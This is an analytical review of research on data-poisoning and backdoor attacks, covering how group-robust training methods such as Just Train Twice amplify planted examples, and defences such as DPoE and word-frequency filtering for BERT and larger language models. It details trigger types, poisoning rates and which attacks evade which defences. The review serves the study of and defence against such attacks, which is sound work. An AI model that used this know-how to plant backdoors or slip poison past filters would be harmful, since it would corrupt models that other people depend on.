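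Doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made the damage much easier to notice. With Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.0% and overall test accuracy to 66.0%. GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was higher, at 74.5%. An attacker who wants the backdoor to go unnoticed therefore has a reason to keep the poisoning rate low on this dataset.

Worst-group accuracy is more likely to expose the subpopulation attack. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice fell to 61.6%, well below the 72.6% that ordinary training reaches on clean data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not report ordinary training on the same poisoned Waterbirds data, but they did so for CelebA:

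| Poisoning rate | WGA, Just Train Twice | WGA, ordinary training | ASR, Just Train Twice | ASR, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 81.7% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 82.2% | 43.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 83.3% | 47.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 83.3% | 42.8% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.5% | 83.3% | 41.1% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 77.9% | 45.0% | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 48.2% | 45.6% | 46.8% | 0.3% |

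Just Train Twice kept its full advantage over ordinary training at poisoning rates up to 0.5%. Its lead was still almost 33 points at 1%, but less than 3 points at 2%.

The sudden fall probably happened because a different group became the worst. The attack labels non-blond people from a majority group as blond. Its success rate is the relative loss of accuracy in that group, so a rate of 46.8% leaves 53.2% of the original accuracy. If the attacked group is the one at 48.2%, its accuracy without poison was 48.2 / 0.532 ≈ 90.6%. The same calculation for a poisoning rate of 1% gives 77.9 / 0.859 ≈ 90.7%. The close match suggests that the attacked group had the lowest accuracy at both poisoning rates.

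The test set supports this reading. It contains 180 blond men, so their accuracy in a single run must be a multiple of 1/180. After rounding, all seven figures for ordinary training and the first five for Just Train Twice match such multiples (83.3% is 150 out of 180), but 77.9% and 48.2% do not. The matches also suggest that the table reports single runs, because averages over three runs would rarely all be multiples of 1/180.

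At a poisoning rate of 2%, Just Train Twice apparently still helped the blond men, but accuracy in a group with roughly 40% of the training data fell from about 91% to 48%. Ordinary training left that group almost unharmed. Since the two methods had nearly equal worst-group accuracies, ordinary training would have been the better choice.

### Whether the attack would have failed under ordinary training

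Just Train Twice fairly clearly made the subpopulation attack on CelebA more effective. With this method, a large group lost 14.1% of its accuracy at a poisoning rate of 1% and 46.8% at 2%, while the attack's success rate under ordinary training never exceeded 0.3%. The results come from single runs, so the exact sizes of the effects are somewhat uncertain.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made one other comparison with ordinary training, using AFR, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on difficult examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the subpopulation attack had a success rate of 2.1% with AFR and 1.0% with ordinary training. At a poisoning rate of 1%, these rose to 14.4% and 5.3%. AFR also had higher worst-group accuracy at both poisoning rates, with 78.4% compared to 70.0% for ordinary training at the 1% rate.

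This experiment used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, according to the paper's text, but CelebA according to the table's caption. The text is probably right, because ordinary training scored 68% to 70% in the worst group, which is close to the roughly 66% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for MultiNLI and far above the 41% to 47% it scored on CelebA. If so, the experiment extends the result to text data as well as to a third method.

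Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues give no backdoor results for ordinary training. Their ideal case is a poor substitute because, on Waterbirds, it gives the poisoned images only about 0.12% of the training weight, compared with 1% under ordinary training.

An ordinarily trained model might well have learned the backdoor too. Lin and colleagues reached success rates near 100% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of only 0.3%, without any group-robust method. They used different images and triggers, so their result does not predict what would happen on CelebA. Still, given their result, it is risky to assume that switching from ordinary training to Just Train Twice would raise the success rate from near zero to 97.7%.

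In further experiments with Just Train Twice, the backdoor succeeded more often with a larger network and with more poisoned images. On Waterbirds, the success rate rose from 20.4% with ResNet-18 to 70.6% with the 50-layer ResNet-50, and stayed at 0.9% in the larger network's ideal case. The effect of network size is in line with what Gupta and colleagues found for subpopulation attacks. With ResNet-18, the success rate was only 3.5% at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, or about 19 images, and 16.8% at a rate of 0.8%.

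The attacker does not need to know the groups, although the main experiments assume this knowledge. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues chose CelebA images by class alone, the backdoor still succeeded on 90.7% of test images with one class as the source and 97.3% with the other. In the ideal case, both figures were 0.5% or lower.

An attack can still fail if the attacker chooses the wrong source group. Backdoors built from three of the four CelebA groups succeeded 91.2% to 97.7% of the time, but one built from blond men succeeded only 0.1% of the time. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues relate this to the group's difficulty, since a model trained on clean data has a much higher average loss on blond men than on the other groups. The attack probably fails because such a model already tends to classify blond men as "not blond". If the attacker gives them that false label, the first model's predictions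 will often match it, so Just Train Twice won't select the images.

### How much training weight the poison receives

The selection rates make it possible to estimate how much of the second model's training data consists of poison. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the original data, Just Train Twice selects a fraction s of it, and each selected image appears λ times. The group's relative weight is then

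p × (s × λ + (1 − s))

A group's share of the new training set is its weight divided by the sum of all groups' weights. For the Waterbirds backdoor with λ = 100, the calculation is as follows.

| Group | Share of original data | Fraction selected | Relative weight | Share of new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 1.0% | 98.5% | 98.5 | 10.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 94.6% | 113.6 | 12.4% |
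| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 36.9% | 142.6 | 15.6% |
| The two majority groups | 94.0% | 5.0% | 559.3 | 61.2% |

The poison's share of the training set is therefore almost eleven times what it was originally. The majority groups still supply most of the new training set, since they are so large that selecting even 5% of them adds more than 200 images. Those images dilute the poison, so raising λ can't increase its share much further, and at the same selection rates the share can't exceed 12%.

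Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested four values of λ and found that the backdoor did not consistently weaken with fewer copies, which suggests that weight alone does not decide whether an attack succeeds. In the table, the poison's share of training comes from the formula above, and the number after ± is the standard deviation over three runs.

| Copies (λ) | Poison's share of training | ASR, standard | ASR, ideal | WGA, standard |
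|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% | 66.6% ± 10.0 | 1.3% | 72.3% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 28.8% ± 6.6 | 0.9% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 20.4% ± 5.9 | 0.5% | 78.0% |
| 150 | 11.2% | 29.4% ± 34.4 | 0.7% | 64.6% |

The attack succeeded most often with the smallest share of poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it. Changing λ also changes the size of the training set and the balance between all the other groups, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the poison's weight. It does show that a developer cannot rely on making fewer copies to weaken a backdoor.

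The CelebA results support the same conclusion. With 50 copies and the selection rates measured on CelebA, the poison makes up about 7.5% of training. That is a smaller share than on Waterbirds with 100 copies, but the attack's success rate is 97.7%, compared with 20.4% on Waterbirds. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that the larger and more varied dataset makes poisoning easier. The number of different poisoned images may also matter, since 1% of the training set is more than 1,600 images on CelebA and only 48 on Waterbirds. A model trained on a hundred copies of one picture may learn to recognise that picture without learning much about the trigger.

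This attack still seems to need some amplification. When Just Train Twice did not copy the poisoned examples, they made up between 0.08% and 0.42% of the Waterbirds training set, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 1.3%. Above a share of about 8%, however, other features of the training determine how well the backdoor works.

Developers who choose λ by worst-group accuracy would be unlikely to choose 20 copies, the setting with the highest attack success rate, because 50 gives the best worst-group accuracy of the four values. But using the same criterion to choose how long to train the first model could help the attack. Stopping after 200 passes through the data gave the best worst-group accuracy (83.1%) and a success rate of 29.5%, whereas stopping after 80 gave 80.9% and 17.7%. Given the size of the spreads, this second pattern is only suggestive.

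### How reliable the results are

The backdoor result on CelebA is the best supported. The success rate varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs, and the gap between the standard and ideal cases is more than 97 points. The Waterbirds backdoor at 1% poisoning is also well supported, with a success rate of 20.4% ± 5.9 compared with 0.5% ± 0.3. Three runs is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

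By contrast, the experiment with the targeted attack provides almost no evidence about amplification. The attack had five target images, so each counts for 20 percentage points. A success rate of 20.0% with no spread means that the model misclassified one target in every run. In the ideal case, 13.3% ± 11.5 means that it misclassified one target in two of the runs and none in the third. The cases therefore differ by only one target in one run. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 targets and found a lower success rate overall, but again almost no difference between the standard and worst cases.

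Results at the higher poisoning rate are less stable. With 2% poison on Waterbirds, the backdoor against Just Train Twice had a success rate of 59.8% ± 45.9. Three runs can have that average and spread only if one success rate was about 10% or lower and the other two were about 70% or higher, so the attack worked well in two runs and nearly failed in the third. With GEORGE, the success rate at the same poisoning rate varied much less, at 52.5% ± 7.1.

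Results for models trained from random parameters instead of pretrained ones are also hard to interpret. With ResNet-50, the success rate was 34.5% ± 26.4 in the standard case and 5.8% ± 4.6 in the ideal case, and worst-group accuracy was only about 40% in both. Just Train Twice barely worked as a group-robust method in that setting, so we can't infer much about the risk when it does work.

The experiments cover only some group-robust methods. GEORGE uses Group DRO, but with inferred groups, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not attack Group DRO with correct group labels. They also did not attack DFR, CVaR DRO or Learning from Failure.

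Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue, without an experiment, that four other methods should have the same weakness, including three that look for disagreement between predictions. They reason that different measures of an example's difficulty tend to agree, and that poisoned examples are difficult when an attack uses few of them. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that a method that selects examples by their loss cannot separate the poison from a minority group. But disagreement does not depend on the class label, so two models may agree completely on a mislabelled photograph that has a very high loss. How often disagreement methods would select such an image is an open question.

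A search for the paper's title found no independent replication and no test of the same problem in large language models, but such a narrow search could easily miss both. All the attacks found on Just Train Twice and GEORGE therefore come from one research group, which worked mostly with two image datasets and with methods published in 2020 and 2021.

The closest evidence on language comes from the AFR experiment, if it used MultiNLI, and from Gupta and colleagues' BERT models, which had only ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues also cite two studies of backdoors in larger language models. Wan and colleagues (2023) found that larger models were more susceptible when developers trained them to follow instructions. Bowen and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in every model family they tested except Google's Gemma-2.

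## Whether a poisoned example can be told from a minority example

The experiments leave open whether the fault lies with Just Train Twice and GEORGE or with any method that has to guess the groups. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue for the second answer, from three premises:

1. Minority examples are hard to learn.
2. Poisoned examples are also hard to learn if the attacker adds only a few.
3. Without group labels, a method has only an example's difficulty to go by.

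It follows that the method amplifies both.

The reported losses on CelebA support the first premise. A model trained without poison had an average loss of 1.90 on blond men, compared with 0.79 on blond women, 0.16 on non-blond women and 0.07 on non-blond men. Small groups vary in difficulty, though. Landbirds on water have more than three times as many training images as waterbirds on land, and the first model misclassifies a much smaller share of them.

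The second premise depends on how many images the attacker poisons. A landbird labelled as a waterbird contradicts the labels of thousands of similar images, so the model can fit it only by memorizing it or by learning the trigger. With 48 such images, neither lowers the average loss much, but learning the trigger lowers it more with each image the attacker adds.

The third premise is exactly true of Just Train Twice. GEORGE clusters representations, so it could in principle put the poison and the minority group in different clusters. But in the experiments it put most of each in the same small cluster, even when it set the number of clusters automatically.

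The method amplifies both poisoned and minority examples as long as they are hard enough to pass its threshold. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, under certain assumptions, some poisoned examples are harder than any minority group.

### Label-flipped copies of the easiest group

The proof assumes two classes and a second attribute with two values, which gives four groups. The first model gives each image two class probabilities that add up to 1. Let p_g be the average probability that the model gives to the correct label in group g. Suppose an attacker copies images from that group and flips the copies' labels. The images do not change, so the model gives the false label an average probability of 1 − p_g.

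Let M be the highest p_g, which belongs to the easiest group. Lemma 4.1 assumes that M is larger than 1 − p_g for every group. It concludes that flipped copies of the easiest group have a lower average probability for their label than any real group has for its own. The proof is short:

1. By assumption, M > 1 − p_g for every group g.
2. Rearranging gives 1 − M < p_g for every group g.
3. The left side is the average probability for the flipped copies of the easiest group, and the right side is the average for a real group.

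The assumption and the conclusion are thus the same inequality written in two ways. Whether it holds in practice depends on whether the averages for the easiest and hardest groups add up to more than 1. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that a realistic attacker can add only a few examples.

The CelebA losses allow a rough check of the condition. A group's average probability for the correct label is at least exp(−average loss), which is exp(−0.07) ≈ 0.93 for non-blond men and exp(−1.90) ≈ 0.15 for blond men. The sum is at least 1.08, so the condition holds. Non-blond men falsely labeled "blond" would get an average probability of at most 0.07 for that label, less than half the minimum for blond men. These losses come from a model trained on clean data, so a poisoned model may differ somewhat.

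The condition can also fail, for example if the easiest group averages 0.95 and the hardest 0.03. The flipped copies would then get 0.05, so the real minority group would be harder than the poisoned copies.

### When a poisoned example has the higher loss

A lower average does not mean that every poisoned example is harder than every minority example. Theorem 4.2 therefore compares one random example of each kind. Let P be the probability that the first model gives to the label of a random flipped copy, and C the probability that it gives to the label of a random minority example. Their averages are μ_P and μ_C, and the lemma guarantees that μ_P is lower. The theorem also assumes that P and C are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. If

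σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) · (μ_C − μ_P)/2

then the poisoned example has the higher loss with a probability above 1 − ε.

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the example with the lower probability has the higher loss. The proof has four steps:

1. Let d be half the distance between the averages. If P falls below the midpoint between them and C falls above it, the poisoned example has the higher loss.
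2. By Cantelli's inequality, a random quantity lands d or more above its average with a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + d²), and the same limit applies below the average. P therefore stays below the midpoint with a probability of at least d²/(σ² + d²), and C stays above it with at least the same probability.
3. Since P and C are independent, both happen with a probability of at least [d²/(σ² + d²)]².
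4. This is at least 1 − ε when σ²/d² is at most 1/√(1 − ε) − 1, which is the theorem's condition.

Suppose the average is 0.40 for the minority group and 0.05 for the poison, and ε is 0.1. Then d is 0.175, the square root in the condition is about 0.233, and σ must be at most 0.233 × 0.175 ≈ 0.041. Raising the required probability from 90% to 99% lowers this limit to about 0.012.

These limits are strict. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to 40% of a minority group's members and 0.07 to the rest, the group's average is 0.40, but its standard deviation is about 0.41, ten times the limit. The 60% with low probabilities look almost as difficult as the poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues do not report the spread in their experiments, so it is unclear whether the condition holds there.

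The conclusion can be true even when the condition fails, because the proof uses loose bounds. Applying Cantelli's inequality directly to the difference C − P raises the limit in the example from 0.041 to 0.082. If the difference followed a normal distribution, a standard deviation of about 0.19 would be small enough.

The other assumptions vary in importance:

- **Equal variances** are unlikely, because an average of 0.05 leaves little room below it and an average of 0.40 leaves plenty on both sides. But the proof also works with two different standard deviations, as long as both are small.
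- **Independence** is a mild assumption. Once the first model is fixed, two examples drawn separately are independent.
- **Label flipping** is the most restrictive assumption. A trigger changes the image, so the probability for the false label is no longer 1 − p_g. It stays close to that value while the model ignores the trigger and rises once the model has learned it. The clean-label attack falls outside the theorem entirely, since its poisoned images are correctly labelled members of the minority group and should be about as hard as the rest of it.

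The lemma also covers only copies of the easiest group. For blond women relabelled as "not blond", the CelebA losses imply only that the average probability of the false label is at most 0.55, so these images may well be easier than blond men. The backdoor built from them still succeeded 91.2% of the time. Just Train Twice copies every misclassified image, however large the error, so the poison does not have to be harder than the minority group.

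### Loss can still carry information

The theorem shows that any rule amplifying every example whose loss exceeds a threshold will fail, because a threshold low enough to include most of the minority group also includes nearly all the poisoned examples.

Loss can still help tell poisoned examples from minority examples. If poisoned examples reliably have the highest losses, a rule could discard the examples with the highest losses and amplify those with the next highest. In the worked example, the midpoint between the averages is 0.225. When σ is at its limit of 0.041, at least 94.9% of the poisoned examples fall below the midpoint and at least 94.9% of the minority group falls above it. With 48 planted images and 56 waterbirds on land, discarding everything below 0.225 would on average remove at least 45 of the planted images and at most 3 of the waterbirds. Just Train Twice cannot do this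 because it records only whether the first model classified each example correctly.

Such a rule would be hard to use safely. The developer doesn't know where the boundary lies, or whether the data is poisoned at all. On clean data, the rule would discard the hardest examples from the minority group, which most need the extra weight. An attacker who knew the rule could also choose images from a harder group so that their losses fell into the amplified band. Trimming the highest losses is an established way to handle outliers, but it assumes that those losses come from bad data.

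### Planted triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a much broader claim, which does not depend on loss. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the dataset.

They support the claim with examples instead of a theorem. In one, they generated images of hats and pasted them onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing any labels. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a test image. In another, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make the model answer "tennis ball". Yingqi Liu and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2019 with deer antlers on CIFAR-10.

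An attacker could plant pictures of cats in hats in one dataset, and photographers could happen to take the same pictures for another, so that the two datasets are identical. An algorithm that receives only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases about whether the pictures are poisoned, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better, it needs an assumption about what natural data or attacks look like.

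The same ambiguity affects small groups. A white square in the corner of 48 bird photographs could be a trigger or a mark left by one photographer's camera. Outside knowledge can settle some of these cases. For example, anyone who knows birds can see that the planted images in the Waterbirds backdoor show landbirds and are therefore mislabeled. In a clean-label attack like the one with hats, the labels are correct, so checking them doesn't reveal the attack.

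Khaddaj and colleagues also examined the assumptions behind existing defences. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the network's representations, that the trigger has a particular size or shape, or that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data. An attacker can design poisoned examples that violate any of these assumptions.

A fourth type assumes that each feature needed for good accuracy appears in more examples than the attacker can plant. The developer can then build a model that no attack of that size can change. This assumption conflicts with group robustness, because a minority group may have no more examples than the attacker can plant. Khaddaj and colleagues consider it unrealistic because many features that matter for accuracy are rare.

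### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the model:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on examples that have the feature but were not used for training, when exactly k training examples have it. The output is a margin, the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other class. The assumption is that the trigger has a higher s(k) than any other feature found in the same number of examples. It applies at one k, the number of poisoned examples expected in a random part of the training set, usually half of it.

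The justification is that a backdoor must make the model respond to the trigger. Without planted examples, the model should not respond to it, so g(0) is low. With all p planted examples, the attack works and g(p) is high, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that any stronger feature would itself make a better backdoor, and that a defence would then have no reason to flag the trigger first.

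This reasoning does not show that the rise happens at the particular k in the assumption, and in one of Khaddaj and colleagues' eight experiments on CIFAR-10 it did not. With 5% of the images poisoned, a random half of the data contained about 1,250 planted images, and adding more had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. Estimated strength ranked a planted image above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99.3%. In the other seven experiments it was between 97.0% and 99.9%.

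Those figures rely on knowing which images were planted. An algorithm that had to find them reached between 74.4% and 95.5%. Removing the images with the highest scores still worked as a defence, cutting the attack success rate from between 16% and 99% to below 4% in every experiment. However, the method requires a lot of computation, as Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each experiment.

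The defence might also harm minority groups. In most experiments it removed 5,000 images, 10% of the training set. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, only 750 images were poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the removed images were clean. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because each added photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed. The features of a neglected minority group could be strong for the same reason. They report results only for CIFAR-10 as a whole, so the experiments do not show whether accuracy fell for small groups.

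### How the number of poisoned examples decides

If the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, poisoned examples should be easy to learn, but the argument about group-robust methods depends on their being hard. Both claims can be true because strength measures how fast the model's output rises as poisoned examples are added, while difficulty depends on how high the output already is. With few poisoned examples, the output can be low even though each additional one would raise it a lot. As more are added, the output becomes high and the examples become easy. The output eventually levels off, as it did in the experiment with 5% poison.

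Khaddaj and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often with more planted images. They ran four dirty-label attacks under ordinary training, one for each combination of two triggers and two poisoning rates. The attacks succeeded 88% and 50% of the time with 750 planted images, and 96% and 99% of the time with 2,500.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) studied the same question mathematically in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They consider an attacker who adds a fixed trigger to a share ρ of the training examples and gives them all one label. Their upper limit on the model's error for triggered inputs has two terms. The first is the error on the whole poisoned dataset, divided by ρ, and the second shrinks as the trigger moves the inputs further from the clean data.

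At a poisoning rate of 1%, the first term is 100 times the overall error, so an overall error of 0.005 would be compatible with an error of 0.5 on triggered inputs. Poisoned examples, like minority examples, are hard partly because they contribute so little to the average.

A high upper limit on the error does not prove that the error will be high. If ρ stays fixed while the dataset grows, the overall error of many learning methods falls towards zero, and the model learns any trigger that is distinct enough. Poisoned examples that make up 1% of the data can therefore be hard to learn in a small dataset but easy to learn in a large one.

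Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when the share of poisoned examples shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. They suspect the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm, and mention nearest-neighbour classifiers as an example. Such a classifier might give each image the most common label among the 101 most similar training images. The attacker would need at least 51 planted images close to the triggered one, however large the dataset. The language-model experiment by Souly and colleagues also suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

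How easily a model learns the poison also depends on the trigger and the training schedule. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, raising the trigger's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased the backdoor's accuracy from 87% to 99%. On CelebA, the first model in Just Train Twice makes only one pass through the data, and it misclassified nearly all of the more than 1,600 poisoned images. Khaddaj and colleagues' models made 24 passes and learned one of the triggers well from 750 images. The datasets and triggers differ, but the short training probably explains part of the contrast. Poison can therefore be hard for the first model to learn, which causes the method to select it, but easy for the final model.

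If the first model learns the poison, Just Train Twice keeps one copy of each poisoned example while duplicating others, so the poison's share of the training data falls. But an attack the first model learns probably works under ordinary training too. Group-robust training therefore helps an attacker most when the attack is too small to succeed without amplification. Some defences look for poison that is easy to learn, for instance by treating the trigger as a shortcut. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these defences to spare minority groups but miss small attacks, which a group-robust method could then strengthen.

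### Methods based on disagreement

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues base their untested claim about disagreement methods partly on when models learn hard examples. They reason that models learn these examples late, so a fully trained model and an earlier version of itself, which some of these methods compare, will give different answers on the poisoned examples.

This is plausible for images in the training set. Given a landbird with the false label "waterbird", the early model would probably answer "landbird", while the later one may have memorized the false label. But selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), the method in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), looks for disagreements on held-out images. Neither model has trained on these images, so neither can have memorized their labels.

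Suppose the attacker has planted landbirds labelled as waterbirds in both the training set and the held-out set. The table shows the expected outcomes for the held-out images. Nobody has measured these outcomes.

| Planted held-out image | Early model | Fully trained model | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, false labels not learned as a general rule | Landbird | Landbird | No |
| Trigger that neither model has learned | Landbird | Landbird | No |
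| Trigger learned late in training | Landbird | Waterbird | Yes |
| Trigger learned early in training | Waterbird | Waterbird | No |

The claim therefore looks right for a backdoor that ordinary training learns late, but doubtful for a subpopulation attack. On CelebA, the attack barely reduced the ordinarily trained model's accuracy on the attacked group, so both versions of the model would probably still agree on the true class.

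The source of the labels also matters. SELF needs class labels only for the held-out images it selects, and LaBonte and colleagues needed as few as 20. If a trusted person labels these images, a selected landbird with a trigger gets the label "landbird" and helps weaken the backdoor. But if the labels come with the data, one false label makes up 5% of a set of 20.

SELF also has a version that selects misclassified images instead of images on which the early and fully trained models disagree. This version compares predictions with the dataset labels, so it should select planted images much as Just Train Twice does. Selecting by disagreement is probably less exposed to false labels, and LaBonte and colleagues found that it also worked best overall, with a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA.

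The argument is not equally strong for the other methods that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues discuss. One, by Kim and colleagues (2022), trains a committee of models and amplifies examples on which they disagree. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect more members to misclassify the poisoned examples, but if all of them do so in the same way, they agree. The argument works only if the method compares each member's prediction with the dataset label. It is stronger for a method by Zhang and colleagues (2022), which pulls together the representations of images with the same label but different predictions. The representation of a landbird labeled "waterbird" would then move closer to those of real waterbirds.

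The strong correlation between measures of difficulty, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also cite, mostly reflects the clean examples when it is calculated across a whole dataset. It can be high even if the measures diverge on the 1% of examples that are poisoned.

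## When correcting for shortcuts removes a backdoor

A backdoor relies on a spurious correlation, because its trigger predicts the attacker's label in the poisoned training set but not in clean data. A method that stops a model from using shortcuts might therefore remove a backdoor instead of strengthening it. Two 2023 defences for text classifiers use this idea and succeed in most of their tests.

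### A small model that absorbs the trigger

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapted an existing technique for correcting shortcuts and called the result denoised product of experts (DPoE). It trains two models together. The small one consists of only the first few layers of a language model, and the main one is the full model. The defence assumes that a trigger is easier to learn than the task itself, so that a model with little capacity will mostly learn the trigger. Training and use go as follows:

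1. For each training text, the small model gives every class a probability b, and the main model gives every class a probability p.
2. DPoE combines the two as softmax(log p + β · log b). With β = 1, this means multiplying the two probabilities for each class and rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. A higher β gives the small model more influence.
3. Both models learn from the loss of the combined prediction. If the small model already predicts the dataset's label with near certainty, the loss is close to zero and the main model learns almost nothing from that text.
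4. A denoising technique limits the damage from false labels.
5. After training, the developer discards the small model and uses the main one alone.

The fourth step is needed because poisoned texts have false labels, whereas in ordinary shortcut correction the labels are usually right. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried four techniques. One, R-Drop, runs each text through the main model twice, with different random parts switched off each time, and penalizes differences between the two predictions. Another gives less weight to texts whose labels the small model predicts confidently.

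The developer also has to choose settings such as β without any data known to be clean. DPoE therefore collects suspicious training texts, for example those whose labels get a probability near 1 from the small model and below 0.2 from the main one. With a good setting, the main model rarely predicts the labels of these texts but still does well on texts that look clean. If the small model has not learned the trigger, the suspicious set will contain little poison, and this check will not reveal the problem.

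The experiments used film reviews (SST-2), offensive tweets (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, or a mixture of all three. The poisoning rate was 5% for the rare words and the fixed sentence, and 20% for the other two. Attack success is the share of triggered test texts that the model assigns to the attacker's class. The table shows this share for BERT, a 2018 language model, without a defence and then with DPoE using R-Drop. The figure in brackets is for a model trained on clean data, which also gets some triggered texts wrong.

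| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8% → 6.1% (11.2%) | 99.8% → 12.6% (21.9%) | 95.8% → 23.0% (25.2%) | 96.8% → 12.7% (20.6%) |
| OffensEval | 99.8% → 7.6% (7.1%) | 100% → 6.1% (6.1%) | 98.6% → 5.0% (5.3%) | 98.9% → 5.9% (4.9%) |
| AG News | 100% → 0.9% (0.7%) | 100% → 0.8% (0.7%) | 99.8% → 11.3% (5.2%) | 99.9% → 10.1% (2.1%) |

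Most of this protection comes from the shortcut correction. Without denoising, attack success rates were between 0.4% and 29.1%. Denoising mainly improved accuracy on clean text, which rose from 89.8% to 94.9% for the rare-word attack on AG News. DPoE also worked on Llama-2-7B, a larger model from 2023, where it cut attack success rates on two datasets from at least 91.9% to at most 19.5%.

The result for sentence structure looks fragile. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2024), which proposes a nested version of the method, retests DPoE on SST-2. The attack success rates were again low for rare words (9.3%) and a fixed sentence (12.5%), but the rate for sentence structure was 90.6%, compared with 95.6% without a defence. The nested version reduced this to 40.0%, or to 12.9% without its pretraining step. Such large differences suggest that the defence's success depends on details of the training,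 possibly including whether the small model learns this trigger at all.

### Words that predict a label too well

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, look for the correlation in the data before any training takes place. For every word and every label they calculate

z = (s − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of training texts that contain the word, s is the share of those texts with the label, and p is the label's share in the whole dataset. The score is high if a word occurs with one label far more often than it would by chance.

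Suppose two labels are equally common. A trigger word that appears in 10,000 texts, all with the same label, has a z-score of 0.5/(0.5/√10,000) = 100. An ordinary word that appears in 2,000 texts, 60% of them with one label, has a z-score of about 8.9.

He and colleagues treat a word as suspicious if its score lies about 18 or more standard deviations from the average, and they remove the training texts that contain the word and have the suspicious label. A second filter does the same for grammatical patterns taken from each sentence's parse tree. The main version applies the grammatical filter, then the word filter, and trains a model on the remaining texts in the ordinary way.

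They tested it on BERT at a poisoning rate of 20%. The task in QNLI, the fourth dataset, is to decide whether a passage answers a question. OLID contains offensive and inoffensive tweets. The figures in brackets again come from a model trained on clean data.

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% → 9.0% (9.0%) | 100% → 3.4% (2.9%) | 95.9% → 29.7% (16.9%) |
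| OLID | 99.9% → 32.8% (32.6%) | 100% → 37.1% (38.5%) | 99.9% → 59.3% (59.0%) |
| AG News | 99.9% → 0.7% (0.6%) | 99.7% → 0.7% (0.7%) | 99.8% → 99.5% (4.1%) |
| QNLI | 100% → 5.6% (5.4%) | 100% → 5.2% (4.2%) | 99.1% → 19.1% (3.9%) |

The filter did about as well as training on clean data when the attack inserted words or sentences. It failed completely against the sentence-structure attack on AG News, even though it removed about 93% of the poisoned texts. The remaining poisoned texts made up roughly 2% of the filtered dataset, which was enough for the backdoor to work.

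What remains can also affect some models more than others. After filtering, the sentence-structure attack on QNLI succeeded 19.1% of the time on BERT but 60.3% of the time on RoBERTa, a later model of similar size.

The filter also has to count the right feature. When He and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, the rare-word attack still succeeded 100% of the time, presumably because the trigger had different neighbours in each text. The filters can also remove a lot of clean data. On AG News with the rare-word attack, they kept only 55.6% of the training set, although 80% of it was clean. Average accuracy hardly changed, but He and colleagues did not measure accuracy by group.

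### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Both sets of results come from language models that are old by 2026 standards. A brief search found no test of either defence from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how well the defences work on current models.

DPoE and He and colleagues' filter were tested only against dirty-label attacks, which use false labels, so their success may not carry over to clean-label attacks. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares four other defences against both kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AG News, two cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks to between 7.4% and 15.8% but left that of clean-label attacks at 85.8% or more. A third showed the opposite pattern, and the fourth was mediocre against both.

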